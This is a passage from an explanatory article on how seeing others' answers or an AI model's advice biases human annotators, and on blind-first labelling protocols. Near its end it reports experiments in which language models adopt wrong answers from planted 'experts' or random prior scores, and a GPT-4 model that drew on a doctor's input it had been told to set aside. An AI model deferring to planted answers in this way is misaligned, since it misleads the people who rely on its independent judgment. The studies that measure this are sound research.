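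Seeing others' judgments can help when most people would be wrong alone, because an independent majority is then reliably wrong. On such questions, the online groups of 100 reached a correct majority 9% of the time when they voted independently and 30% of the time when they saw the tally. Groups of 15 showed no such gain. The experiments included few of these questions, and a team rarely knows in advance which items most of its annotators will misjudge.

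### Tests with estimates and ratings

People giving numerical estimates can compromise between their own answer and someone else's. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the police registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with others.

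When students saw the others' estimates, their own moved closer together. The group's collective error, measured as the squared distance between its average and the truth, did not fall significantly, but confidence rose. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so an outsider using that range as a guide would have been more easily misled. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes a similar danger, in which influence gathers a group's estimates around a biased value and can give its members a false impression that they have found the answer.

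An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain who gains from the exchange:

$$\text{average individual error} = \text{collective error} + \text{diversity}$$

Errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If diversity falls while the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must fall. A typical student therefore ended up closer to the truth, even though the group's collective estimate had barely improved. Individual voters in Frey and van de Rijt's study became more accurate in the same way.

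The collective error did fall slightly, mostly when students saw the average, but this was partly an accident of the questions. Switzerland had 198 murders in 2006. The typical first guess was a little too low, at 174, while a few enormous guesses pushed the ordinary average up to 838. Showing that average pulled the low guesses upwards, towards the truth. (To limit the effect of the enormous guesses, Lorenz and colleagues measured the collective error on a logarithmic scale.)

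Ratings have no correct answer that could bring a group back after early votes sway it. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe a five-month experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial up-vote or down-vote at the start and left the others alone. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they had to randomise because a comment with many early up-votes may simply be good, so later up-votes would not prove that anyone had followed the crowd.

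The next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes drew some further down-votes but had no such lasting effect, because other users' corrective up-votes roughly cancelled them out. MIT News reports that positive herding appeared in sections such as politics and business but not in economics or general news.

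Part of the increase came from more people voting. Taylor and colleagues followed the same users over time and found that the artificial votes also changed the proportion of up-votes those users gave, so at least some of the effect was a change of opinion. Paid annotators rate every item they are given, so only the change of opinion would carry over to their work. The sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to that site, which the experiment could not determine.

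### When exchange improves the average

Other experiments have found that seeing others' answers can make estimates more accurate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people revise numerical estimates after seeing those of others in a network. In decentralised networks, where each person's estimate is seen by a similar number of people, the group's average became more accurate even as individual estimates grew more alike. In centralised networks, where many people see one person's estimate, the average was more likely to get worse. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, also found that estimates improved when people saw others' answers, whether in full or as an average.

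Equal exchange can improve a group's average if the more accurate people revise less. Suppose the true value is 100, two people guess 100 and two guess 140, so the average is 120. All four see that average and revise. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it, the average stays at 120. But if the accurate pair move 10% of the way, to 102, and the others move 50%, to 130, the new average is 116. If instead the accurate pair moved 50% and the others 10%, the average would rise to 124. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate people did tend to revise less.

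In a centralised network, one estimate can outweigh all the rest. Suppose n annotators have an average estimate x̄, and each moves a fraction w of the way towards the same displayed value A. The group's new average is

$$(1-w)\,\bar{x} + w\,A$$

With 25 annotators who each move halfway, the displayed value has a weight of 50% in the result and each annotator's own estimate has a weight of 2%. If the errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the new average is

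$$\frac{(1-w)^2 s^2}{n} + w^2 s_A^2$$

where s is an annotator's typical error and s_A is the typical error of the displayed value. The table applies this to 25 annotators with a typical error of 10, whose average has a typical error of 2.0 if they see nothing.

| Typical error of the displayed value | Error of the average if annotators move 30% | Error of the average if annotators move 50% |
|---|---|---|
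| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

In the middle row, the displayed value is twice as accurate as any annotator, and an annotator who moves halfway towards it cuts their typical error from 10 to 5.6. Yet the group's average gets worse, because every estimate now shares the displayed value's error. The effective number of judges among the 25 annotators is now about four. The display clearly improves the average only in the top row, where the displayed value is as accurate as the whole crowd.

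A model whose answer is shown to every annotator is like the central person in a highly centralised network. It may be even more dominant, because its displayed label normally stays fixed, while a person can revise their judgment after hearing from others. Evidence that discussion among equals helps therefore only weakly supports showing everyone the same model's answer.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of network centralisation depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. In the Swiss murder question, for example, showing people the average helped only because the typical guess was too low. Yes/no labels are a harder case because they have no middle value to move to. Anyone who gives way switches sides completely,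 so a narrow majority can quickly become a large one whether or not it is right.

### Showing a verdict or showing the evidence

Cascades occur because people see what others chose but not why. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a setting in which people see the earlier signals themselves. The two settings produce the same choices until a cascade starts. After that, a line of people who see only choices never changes course. When people see signals, each new signal adds to what later people know, even if the person who received it follows the crowd, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes the group's choice. In the worked example, seeing signals would reduce the share of lines that settle on the wrong answer from one in five towards zero.

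A bare label such as "negative" gives an annotator a conclusion without the evidence behind it, so they can only weigh the reputation of its source against their own reading. If the model also marks the words that support its label, the annotator can check them. For example, if a model labels a film review negative and marks the phrase "not bad at all", even an annotator who generally trusts the model can see the mistake.

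Like bare labels, tallies don't show whether annotators judged independently. "Four of five annotators chose yes" may describe four separate judgments, or one judgment that three other annotators copied. A team that records which annotators saw earlier answers can at least tell later reviewers how many votes were independent.

Annotators who see evidence for a label may copy it less blindly, but their judgments are still not independent. Evidence is useful only if it is credible, and a model's written explanation may not be the real basis for its label. Evidence can also direct everyone's attention to the same place. If five annotators all study the marked phrase and miss a sarcastic remark two lines later, they share an error, just as they would if they had copied the label.

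Teams can get some of the benefits of exchange without starting a cascade by collecting independent answers first. *Crowd Classification Problem (2021)* summarizes earlier research on forecasting and estimation as recommending that people make their own estimates, then discuss them with equal participation, and that the manager use the group's resulting opinion. Frey and van de Rijt likewise cite experiments in which groups improved when people voted independently and then revised their votes after seeing one another's. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply the same concern to combining human and AI decisions by having the first human and the machine decide separately before anyone compares their answers.

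## Whether the human or the model should judge first

Many organisations use an advice-first workflow. In Catalonia, for example, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes the estimate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. Because officials don't record their own judgment before seeing the estimate, their decisions don't show whether they studied each case and reached the same view or just accepted the estimate.

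Several research teams have tried to measure how much the order matters by giving people the same task both ways.

### Radiologists reading X-rays

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave every finding a confidence score and red-flagged those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the tool's output and could then revise their answers. For the correct answers, 10 to 13 other radiologists had labelled each image independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had marked it.

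The advice-first group agreed with the tool on 91% of findings and the blind-first group on 89%. These averages understate much of the difference because most findings were absent and unflagged. When the tool flagged a finding, the advice-first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the blind-first group 65%. The gap came mainly from findings that need no urgent care, where the rates were 76% and 65%. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists put more effort into these regardless of the tool's output.

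Radiologists who saw the tool's output first followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, than those who first judged on their own. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the reference labels are most trustworthy there. When the tool was right, radiologists who saw its output first were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the tool was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

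Across all findings, the advice-first group was 91% accurate, the blind-first group 90% and the tool alone 94%. But only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%.

The blind-first group rarely used the tool's advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that differed from the tool's. They found the tool useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the advice-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening an analysis they have just finished. If so, following a blind-first protocol may be much like working without the tool.

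The experiment was small, and the differences between the groups are uncertain. The radiologists also had no patient history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

### Lay people judging defendants

Agudo and colleagues modelled two experiments on the RisCanvi screen, which has buttons for confirming or changing the system's estimate. In the first, 150 people in Spain read about three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated it, correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group did these steps in the opposite order.

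On the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 37% of the people who had seen the rating judged correctly, compared with 66% of those who had not yet seen it. Correct ratings improved accuracy. On the first two cases, 63% of the people who had seen the AI's ratings got both right, compared with 35% of those who had not.

These comparisons are between people who had seen advice and people who had not, so they measure the effect of the advice more than the effect of the order. The blind-first group later saw the wrong rating too, and only 43% of them gave the correct answer when asked to confirm or change their first one, so committing to a judgment had given them little protection. In the advice-first group, 37% of final answers on that case were correct, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

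At the confirm-or-change step, only 17% of people adopted the wrong rating outright, while about 45% moved to "medium", which counted as an error.

The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. The witness statements were clearer, and people rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, ratings averaged 18 among people who had not seen the AI's wrong rating and 28 among those who had. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who had not seen it and 71 for those who had. Correct advice moved the averages by only 2 to 4 points. At the confirm-or-change step, the order again made no clear difference. All three wrong-advice cases were judged correctly by 31% of the blind-first group and 30% of the advice-first group.

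Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should probably judge first and then have the AI check their judgment for mistakes. They add that a third party, such as a human auditor or committee, should settle any disagreement, because wrong AI advice led people to change even judgments they had already made correctly.

### Doctors using language models

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with a language model. They gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. Two graders scored the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

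In the advice-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could read its analysis before answering. In the blind-first group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and could revise those answers.

The advice-first group scored 85% on average. The blind-first group averaged 75% before consulting the model and 82% afterward. The final difference of three percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for the blind-first group to an eight-point advantage for the advice-first group. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the advice-first group did significantly better, by about 9%. In the blind-first group, the score for that part rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the model and fell in 12. The published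 results do not separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong.

The blind-first group may also have received worse advice, because the model was shown their answers. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes an instruction telling the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's input, but the model did not reliably follow it. In a sample of blind-first cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. Lists produced without any doctor's answers contained all three of a blind-first doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The trial therefore compared an independent first opinion with a second opinion that partly repeated the doctor's.

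In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors difficult kidney cases. Doctors in one group made a diagnosis, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could then revise. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 25% of cases before they saw the suggestions and 58% afterwards, compared with 37% for a control group that worked without AI. The gap between 25% and 37% suggests that doctors who judge first may do so less accurately when a model's advice will follow. The trial did not test showing the advice first.

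The doctors with GPT-5 therefore did worse on their own than the control group. They may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise. They also had less experience, with a median of 10 years compared with 15, and some of the gap may be chance. Only one of their 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but GPT-5's suggestion was probably correct for many of those 69. When GPT-5 was right and they were initially wrong, they corrected nearly half of their answers.

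### Experiments that favour neither order, or the model first

In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, Introzzi found no significant difference between showing people a model's estimate from the start and showing it after they had made their own. About 40 people in the United Kingdom estimated the asking prices of 60 London homes from photographs and a short description. They did the first 20 alone. For another 20, they saw an estimate from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at the same time as the home, and for the remaining 20, they saw it only after making their own. The same people worked in both orders, which reduces the problem that people differ in skill.

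Participants' average error was about £125,000 without advice, £85,000 when the advice came first and £79,000 when it came second. Gemini's average error was £66,000. In the blind-first trials, people's initial estimates were as accurate as those they made when no advice would follow, so there was no sign that they took less care when expecting advice, as the kidney trial suggested they might.

These participants relied heavily on the advice in either order. Their unaided estimates were on average £129,000 away from Gemini's. With advice, the distance fell to £39,000 when they saw it before making their own estimate and £44,000 when they saw it afterwards. Even after committing to a number, they moved about two-thirds of the way to Gemini's. The radiologists almost never changed their readings. Most people know they are guessing when they price a stranger's home, but a radiologist has professional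 reasons to stand by a reading. The order may matter most for people who are reluctant to change their minds.

Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, found that advice reduced error much more when people saw it before making their own estimate. The 183 crowdworkers played the role of an investor and estimated each start-up's chance of success from four ratings. People tend to under-react to evidence in such tasks, so they rate poor prospects too high and good ones too low. The average error was 20.7 percentage points without advice, 18.6 when the advice followed a first estimate, and 12.7 when the advice appeared together with the ratings.

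However, the AI's advice in this experiment was always exactly right, although participants heard that it was 80% accurate, so someone who copied it without reading the ratings would have had zero error. The experiment therefore shows that people use advice more when they see it first, but it cannot show that they weigh the evidence better.

Seeing advice first can push people away from it as well as draw them towards it. Joaquin describes a 2015 study by Rader and colleagues in which people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. When the advice was close to a typical guess, people who saw it first ended up further from it than people who saw it after making their own guess. Rader and colleagues suggest that people who see a number first ask themselves whether the truth is higher or lower, which pushes them away from it. When the advice was extreme, people who saw it first stayed closer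 to it, and their guesses were less accurate.

Other experiments with lay people and AI advice have also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton detected neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy between the orders in a 2021 experiment on predicting rearrest. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the probability that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who first made their own prediction were the most accurate, but only by a small margin.

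Agudo and colleagues report that people who decided before seeing a wrong AI answer did better than people who saw it first. They also followed it less, although they still followed it sometimes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, since it makes people think before they can rely on the AI. In their study, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. Making people decide first gave about the same overall accuracy as making them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Such measures also lowered people's trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it.

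The table compares the final answers from five of these experiments. Higher numbers are better for accuracy and scores, but worse for errors.

| Task and measure | No advice | Advice first | Own judgment first | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray findings, accuracy | – | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Defendants (first experiment), accuracy on the wrong-advice case | 66% | 37% | 43% | 0% |
| Medical cases, average score | 75% | 85% | 82% | 87% |
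| London homes, average error | £125,000 | £85,000 | £79,000 | £66,000 |
| Start-ups, average error in points | 20.7 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 0 |

Except with the start-ups, the choice of order changed the final answer much less than the advice itself did.

Judging first added little time. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the blind-first group took 688 seconds per case and the advice-first group took 631, a difference that was not significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, after the researchers excluded six blind-first doctors who had not followed the instructions.

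### Is following advice a bias?

Researchers often say that people who follow wrong advice have anchored on it. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that using information is not a bias just because it turns out to be wrong. The essay's main example is a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a class while showing them a model's prediction.

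Rastogi and colleagues told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and picked practice examples on which this was true. They did so "to induce anchoring bias", as they explain in a passage that Collins quotes. On the test items, the model was right about 66% of the time. The researchers then reversed eight of its 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%, and looked at how often workers followed the reversed predictions.

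Suppose a worker is right 65% of the time alone. A worker who believes the researchers' claim that the model is 85% accurate should follow the model whenever the two disagree. But the model's real accuracy is 58%, so the worker should overrule it. The workers' errors could therefore come entirely from trusting the false figure the researchers gave them.

In a second experiment, workers without the model's advice did better than workers with it on items the model got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring does harm. Collins points out that workers with advice did better on items the model got right, and that a person could avoid both effects only by ignoring the model completely. The experiment also tested an adaptive display, which gave workers more time when the model was unsure. By Collins's reading of the charts, every change that made workers follow fewer wrong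 predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Collins argues that people more often give advice too little weight than too much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 studies and found that people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The London house price estimates fit this pattern, since participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted Gemini's estimate every time.

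The objection also applies to the experiments with defendants, where Agudo and colleagues planted wrong advice in a third of the cases and did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. If an AI is right in two cases out of three, its rating should double or halve the odds of guilt. In the second experiment, when the witness statements pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the AI's rating put guilt at 18 out of 100 on average. Read as a probability, this gives odds of 18 to 82. A rating of "high probability of guilt" should double these to 36 to 82, a probability of about 31%, and people who had seen that rating put guilt at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, people who had not seen the rating put guilt at 80. By the same calculation, a rating that pointed to innocence should lower this to 66, and people who had seen one put guilt at 71.

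By this standard, wrong advice moved people slightly less than it should have moved someone who knew how accurate the AI was. Correct advice should have moved the averages by about 9 points but moved them by only 2 to 4. The calculation is rough because it treats an average rating as one person's probability. Still, it gives little reason to call the participants' response to the wrong advice a bias, even though it made their answers worse.

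### How to separate anchoring from sensible updating

An experiment that varies the order has an advantage here, because the order should make no difference to someone who weighs evidence correctly. In terms of odds,

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \text{odds from own reading} \times \text{odds from the advice}$$

The product is the same whichever piece of evidence comes first. If final answers differ systematically between the two orders, people in at least one group are not combining the evidence properly, provided that both groups get the same advice and study the item equally closely. In the trial with GPT-4, the two groups did not get the same advice. People who see an answer at the start may also study the item less closely.

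When the two orders produce different judgments, people who see the model's advice first may be relying on it too heavily, or people who judge first may be sticking too closely to their first answer. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how often the advice was right when people rejected it.

The X-ray figures allow a rough estimate of how often the tool was right when it and the radiologists disagreed. The blind-first radiologists disagreed with the tool on about 11% of findings, and the tool was about 4 percentage points more accurate than they were. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. Of all findings, then, about 7.5% were disagreements where the tool was right, and about 3.5% were disagreements where the radiologists were right. This means the tool was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. The same calculation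 also gives about two-thirds for the advice-first group. Measured against the reference labels, both groups gave the tool too little weight, and the blind-first group was further off.

The same experiment contains the best evidence of anchoring in the strict sense. The tool displayed its confidence score beside every finding, so the red flag added no information about the X-ray. Findings scored at 59% and 60% have almost the same evidence behind them, but only the second gets a flag. Radiologists in the advice-first group marked 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the blind-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%.

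Some increase is natural, since higher scores should go with more real findings. The blind-first group rarely changed an answer after seeing a flag, so most of their increase probably reflects what was in the X-rays. The advice-first group's larger jump is harder to justify. The simpler explanation is that a red flag draws people to a finding, though a radiologist might reasonably treat the threshold as the developers' advice on where to set the cutoff. So the advice-first group seems to have overreacted to the flags while giving the tool too little weight overall.

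Telling people honestly how accurate the advice is would make these questions easier to answer. In *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, Suffel (2026) has designed a laboratory experiment that varies the order of the human and AI judgments and whether participants receive a warning about the AI's accuracy. A sensible user who learns that the advice is unreliable should give it less weight in either order.

### Which order to choose

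The human should judge first for a fair test of the model, whether or not following advice is a bias. In the first experiment with defendants, 66% of people who judged the third case before seeing the AI's rating answered correctly, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. A majority vote would therefore have exposed the AI's error only among the people who judged first.

High agreement among annotators doesn't show that they judged independently. The radiologists who saw the tool's output first agreed with one another more (kappa 0.55) than those who made their first judgment without it (kappa 0.49).

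If a project's only goal is to test the model, there is no reason to show annotators its answer. If they never see it, they also won't be tempted to rush a first answer that they can correct later.

When the aim is the best final decision, the choice depends mainly on how good the model is. Suppose that showing advice first raises people's accuracy by G percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by L points when the model is wrong. Advice-first then gives more correct decisions if the model's accuracy is above

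$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

For the X-ray findings with the most trustworthy labels, G was 2 and L was 4, so the break-even accuracy is about 67%. The tool was right on 94% of all findings, well above this level. The break-even estimate is uncertain because differences this small could be partly chance. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, but a hospital may care much more about a missed tumour than about a false alarm.

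Seeing the tool's advice first also helped the radiologists notice which of their answers needed a second look. When they marked a critical finding that the tool had not flagged, the advice-first group wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for the blind-first group, although these rates varied widely between individuals. If people who see the advice only after finishing barely look at it, they may lose this benefit.

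When people see the model's advice first, there is no record of what they would have decided alone. If the model becomes less accurate, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner, its users may become less accurate too, and their agreement with the model will not reveal the problem. The hospital can guard against this by asking people to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's advice.

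## How to run a blind-first protocol

People who have seen a model's answer cannot simply set it aside. In *Biased and Biasing*, a review of cognitive bias in the legal system, Dror (2025) calls the belief that willpower removes bias an "illusion of control" and notes that trying to resist a bias can strengthen it. A blind-first protocol therefore controls what each judge sees before answering.

### The steps and their reasons

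1. Fix the items and the instructions before anyone reads the model's output. Otherwise the team may settle unclear cases in the way the model does without noticing. The model should get the same instructions as the annotators, because they can change its answers a great deal. When the *WhoSaidIt* team removed its detailed guidelines from the prompt, the F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for spotting adult speakers fell from 0.83 to 0.59.
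2. Collect each person's judgment privately, with a confidence level and a short reason. Privacy prevents cascades among annotators. The confidence level separates a guess from a firm view, and a reason that points to words in the item lets someone check the evidence later. People should give both before the reveal, since they may adjust them to fit the model's answer afterwards.
3. Lock the answer and record the time. The time-stamp shows that the answer came before the reveal, and also what the person could have known. This matters most in forecasting, where news keeps arriving. Douven compared each model with the market price from the day its training data ended, as well as with the closing price, which reflected later events.
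4. Run the model without the human answer in its input. This means a new session, with no labels in the prompt, the attached files or any stored memory. If the model runs only after the human answers are locked, there is no output for an annotator to glimpse early.
5. Reveal the model's answer, preferably after a whole batch, so that annotators do not learn its habits as they work. A team that only wants to test the model can skip this step and the next.
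6. Store any revision as a separate value, so that the first answer survives.
7. Send disagreements to an adjudicator who does not know which answer came from whom. The software should compare the model's answer with the human's *first* answer. If it used the revised one, items on which the annotator gave way would never reach the adjudicator. A random sample of agreed items should go too, to catch shared mistakes.

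### One item from start to finish

Suppose a team is testing whether a model can spot app reviews that report a billing problem. One review reads: "Love this app! Only had to cancel three times before they stopped charging me." The annotator reads it quickly, takes it for praise and answers "no". The model answers "yes". The next day the annotator sees the model's answer, rereads the review and changes the answer to "yes". The adjudicator sees the review, along with the two original answers in random order, and picks "yes".

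| What is stored | Value |
|---|---|
| Item and instructions | Review 412; instructions version 3, fixed 2 March |
| First human answer | No, 70% confident |
| Human reason | "Happy customer, no complaint" |
| Locked | 4 March, 10:12, annotator 7 |
| Model input | Review and instructions version 3 only |
| Model answer | Yes |
| Model reason | "Charges continued after the user cancelled" |
| Model run | 4 March, 18:00, with the exact model version |
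| Revealed to annotator | 5 March, 09:30 |
| Revised human answer | Yes, 90% confident |
| Shown to adjudicator | Answer A: yes. Answer B: no. Sources hidden |
| Adjudicated answer | Yes, 5 March, 14:05, adjudicator 2 |

The team measures unaided human performance using the annotator's first answer. It scores both that answer and the model's against the adjudicated answer, so on this item the annotator is wrong and the model is right. If the software had overwritten the annotator's "no" with "yes", the annotator and the model would appear in the record to have reached the same answer independently.

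### Precedents in forensic science

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene, which is often smudged, with a clean print from a suspect. An examiner who studies the suspect's print first may then find its features in the smudge. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Government inspectors found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

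Linear sequential unmasking, a procedure Dror helped develop, requires the examiner to analyse and document the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. It also restricts the changes an examiner may make afterwards, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* says examiners should document any they make. In a labelling project, the item corresponds to the crime-scene print and the model's answer to the suspect's print.

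The need for such a procedure is well documented. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines. Seeing a machine's output can bias people's judgments, just as seeing a suspect's print can. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people judged two faces more alike when told that the software had found them similar, even though the experimenters had assigned the scores at random.

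The clearest measurement of how knowing an earlier judgment affects a later one comes from verification, where a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of real firearms cases, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status, which suggests that annotators may defer most to a model with a strong reputation. Although the higher rate of disagreement does not show that the blind examiners were right more often, it shows that the informed ones were not checking independently. In 2024 an Oregon court refused to admit a firearms verification for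 this reason.

Blind checks still miss some errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* looked at cases in which examiners had wrongly ruled out a true match. It estimates that an independent second examiner would have disagreed with 81% of these decisions and corroborated the other 19%. A second blind look by the same person also catches many errors. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they avoided repeating 70% of their errors.

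### Precedents in radiology and group estimation

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's decision. The first radiologist's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were false alarms. These results show the effect of adding a second independent reader, but not the effect of the blinding itself.

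*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. The blinded second readers recalled 4.73% of women and the unblinded ones 5.18%, a gap of 0.45 percentage points. But the first readers' recall rate was also 0.26 points lower when the second reader was blinded, and blinding could not have affected them because they had already decided. Differences between the screening centres or the women may therefore explain more than half of the gap. After arbitration of disagreements, the recall rate was 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without, so any effect on the final decision was small.

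In the Delphi method, a similar practice from group forecasting, a coordinator collects private estimates from experts, sends everyone an anonymous summary and asks for revised estimates, often over several rounds. Lorenz and colleagues used much the same procedure in their Zurich experiment and found that estimates moved closer together, which is a reason to keep the first-round estimates.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) applied the idea to language models forecasting the football World Cup. Each model gave private probabilities, and then groups of models agreed on a joint forecast. This produced 12 private forecasts and four joint ones for each event, all made before the round's first match. The study did not ask the models for a second private forecast after the discussion, so we cannot tell from its records which models changed their view and which merely went along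 with the group. The separate revision in step 6 preserves that information.

### Blind first answers in AI datasets

The most detailed AI example is the relabelling of MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some of its questions refer to missing figures or have doubtful answers. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which tested Google's Med-Gemini models, 18 primary care doctors relabelled all 1,273 test questions, with at least three doctors per question. Each doctor first chose one or more answers and said whether any information was missing. The doctor then saw the official answer and decided whether to change their own.

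Two doctors' answers overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the official answer and by about 75% afterwards. Seeing it may have reminded doctors of something they had forgotten, or they may have deferred to it. The study counted a question as mislabelled only if doctors still rejected the official answer after seeing it, which gave an error rate of 2.9% when all three members of a panel had to agree. If some doctors deferred to a wrong answer, the true rate is higher.

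The blind answers alone would also have been inadequate, because the doctors were general practitioners answering questions from many specialties and would have flagged many correct official answers. The researchers kept both rounds, so they could identify the questions on which doctors switched to the official answer and send them to a specialist who had not seen that answer.

In the validation of GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, experts also answered each question before they saw the author's answer.

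The annotators in *WhoSaidIt*, who also answered first, missed labels more often than they assigned wrong ones. Measured against the final labels, more than 90% of the labels they assigned were correct for eight of the nine speaker attributes. But they often missed about half of the cases where a label applied. These figures come from a subset with extra disagreements, so they probably exaggerate how much the annotators missed overall. Still, annotators who make mostly this kind of mistake have much to gain from seeing the model's answer after giving their own.

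### When the human answer reaches the model

Models also follow people. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) gave four language models yes/no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. When nine "experts" all gave the wrong answer, the models gave it too on 37% of reading questions, 39% of reasoning questions and 64% of moral questions. When the wrong answers supposedly came from nine other language models, the figures were 16%, 16% and 39%. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, since the models made errors on 10% to 12% of the reading questions without any hint. Following nine unanimous experts may be sensible, but a researcher who puts expert labels in the prompt and then measures the model's agreement with those experts learns little about the model.

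An earlier score can have this effect even when its source isn't given. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers added a note to the prompt that described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which they had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points and it passed 22 percentage points fewer texts, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. Some of the drop may come from the rest of the note, which also gave an attempt number.

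The same team tested GPT-4.1 on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. Among messages an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it did not see the earlier label and 11% when it did. When the researchers planted a wrong label on messages the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 switched to it in 10% of the cases it would otherwise have judged correctly.

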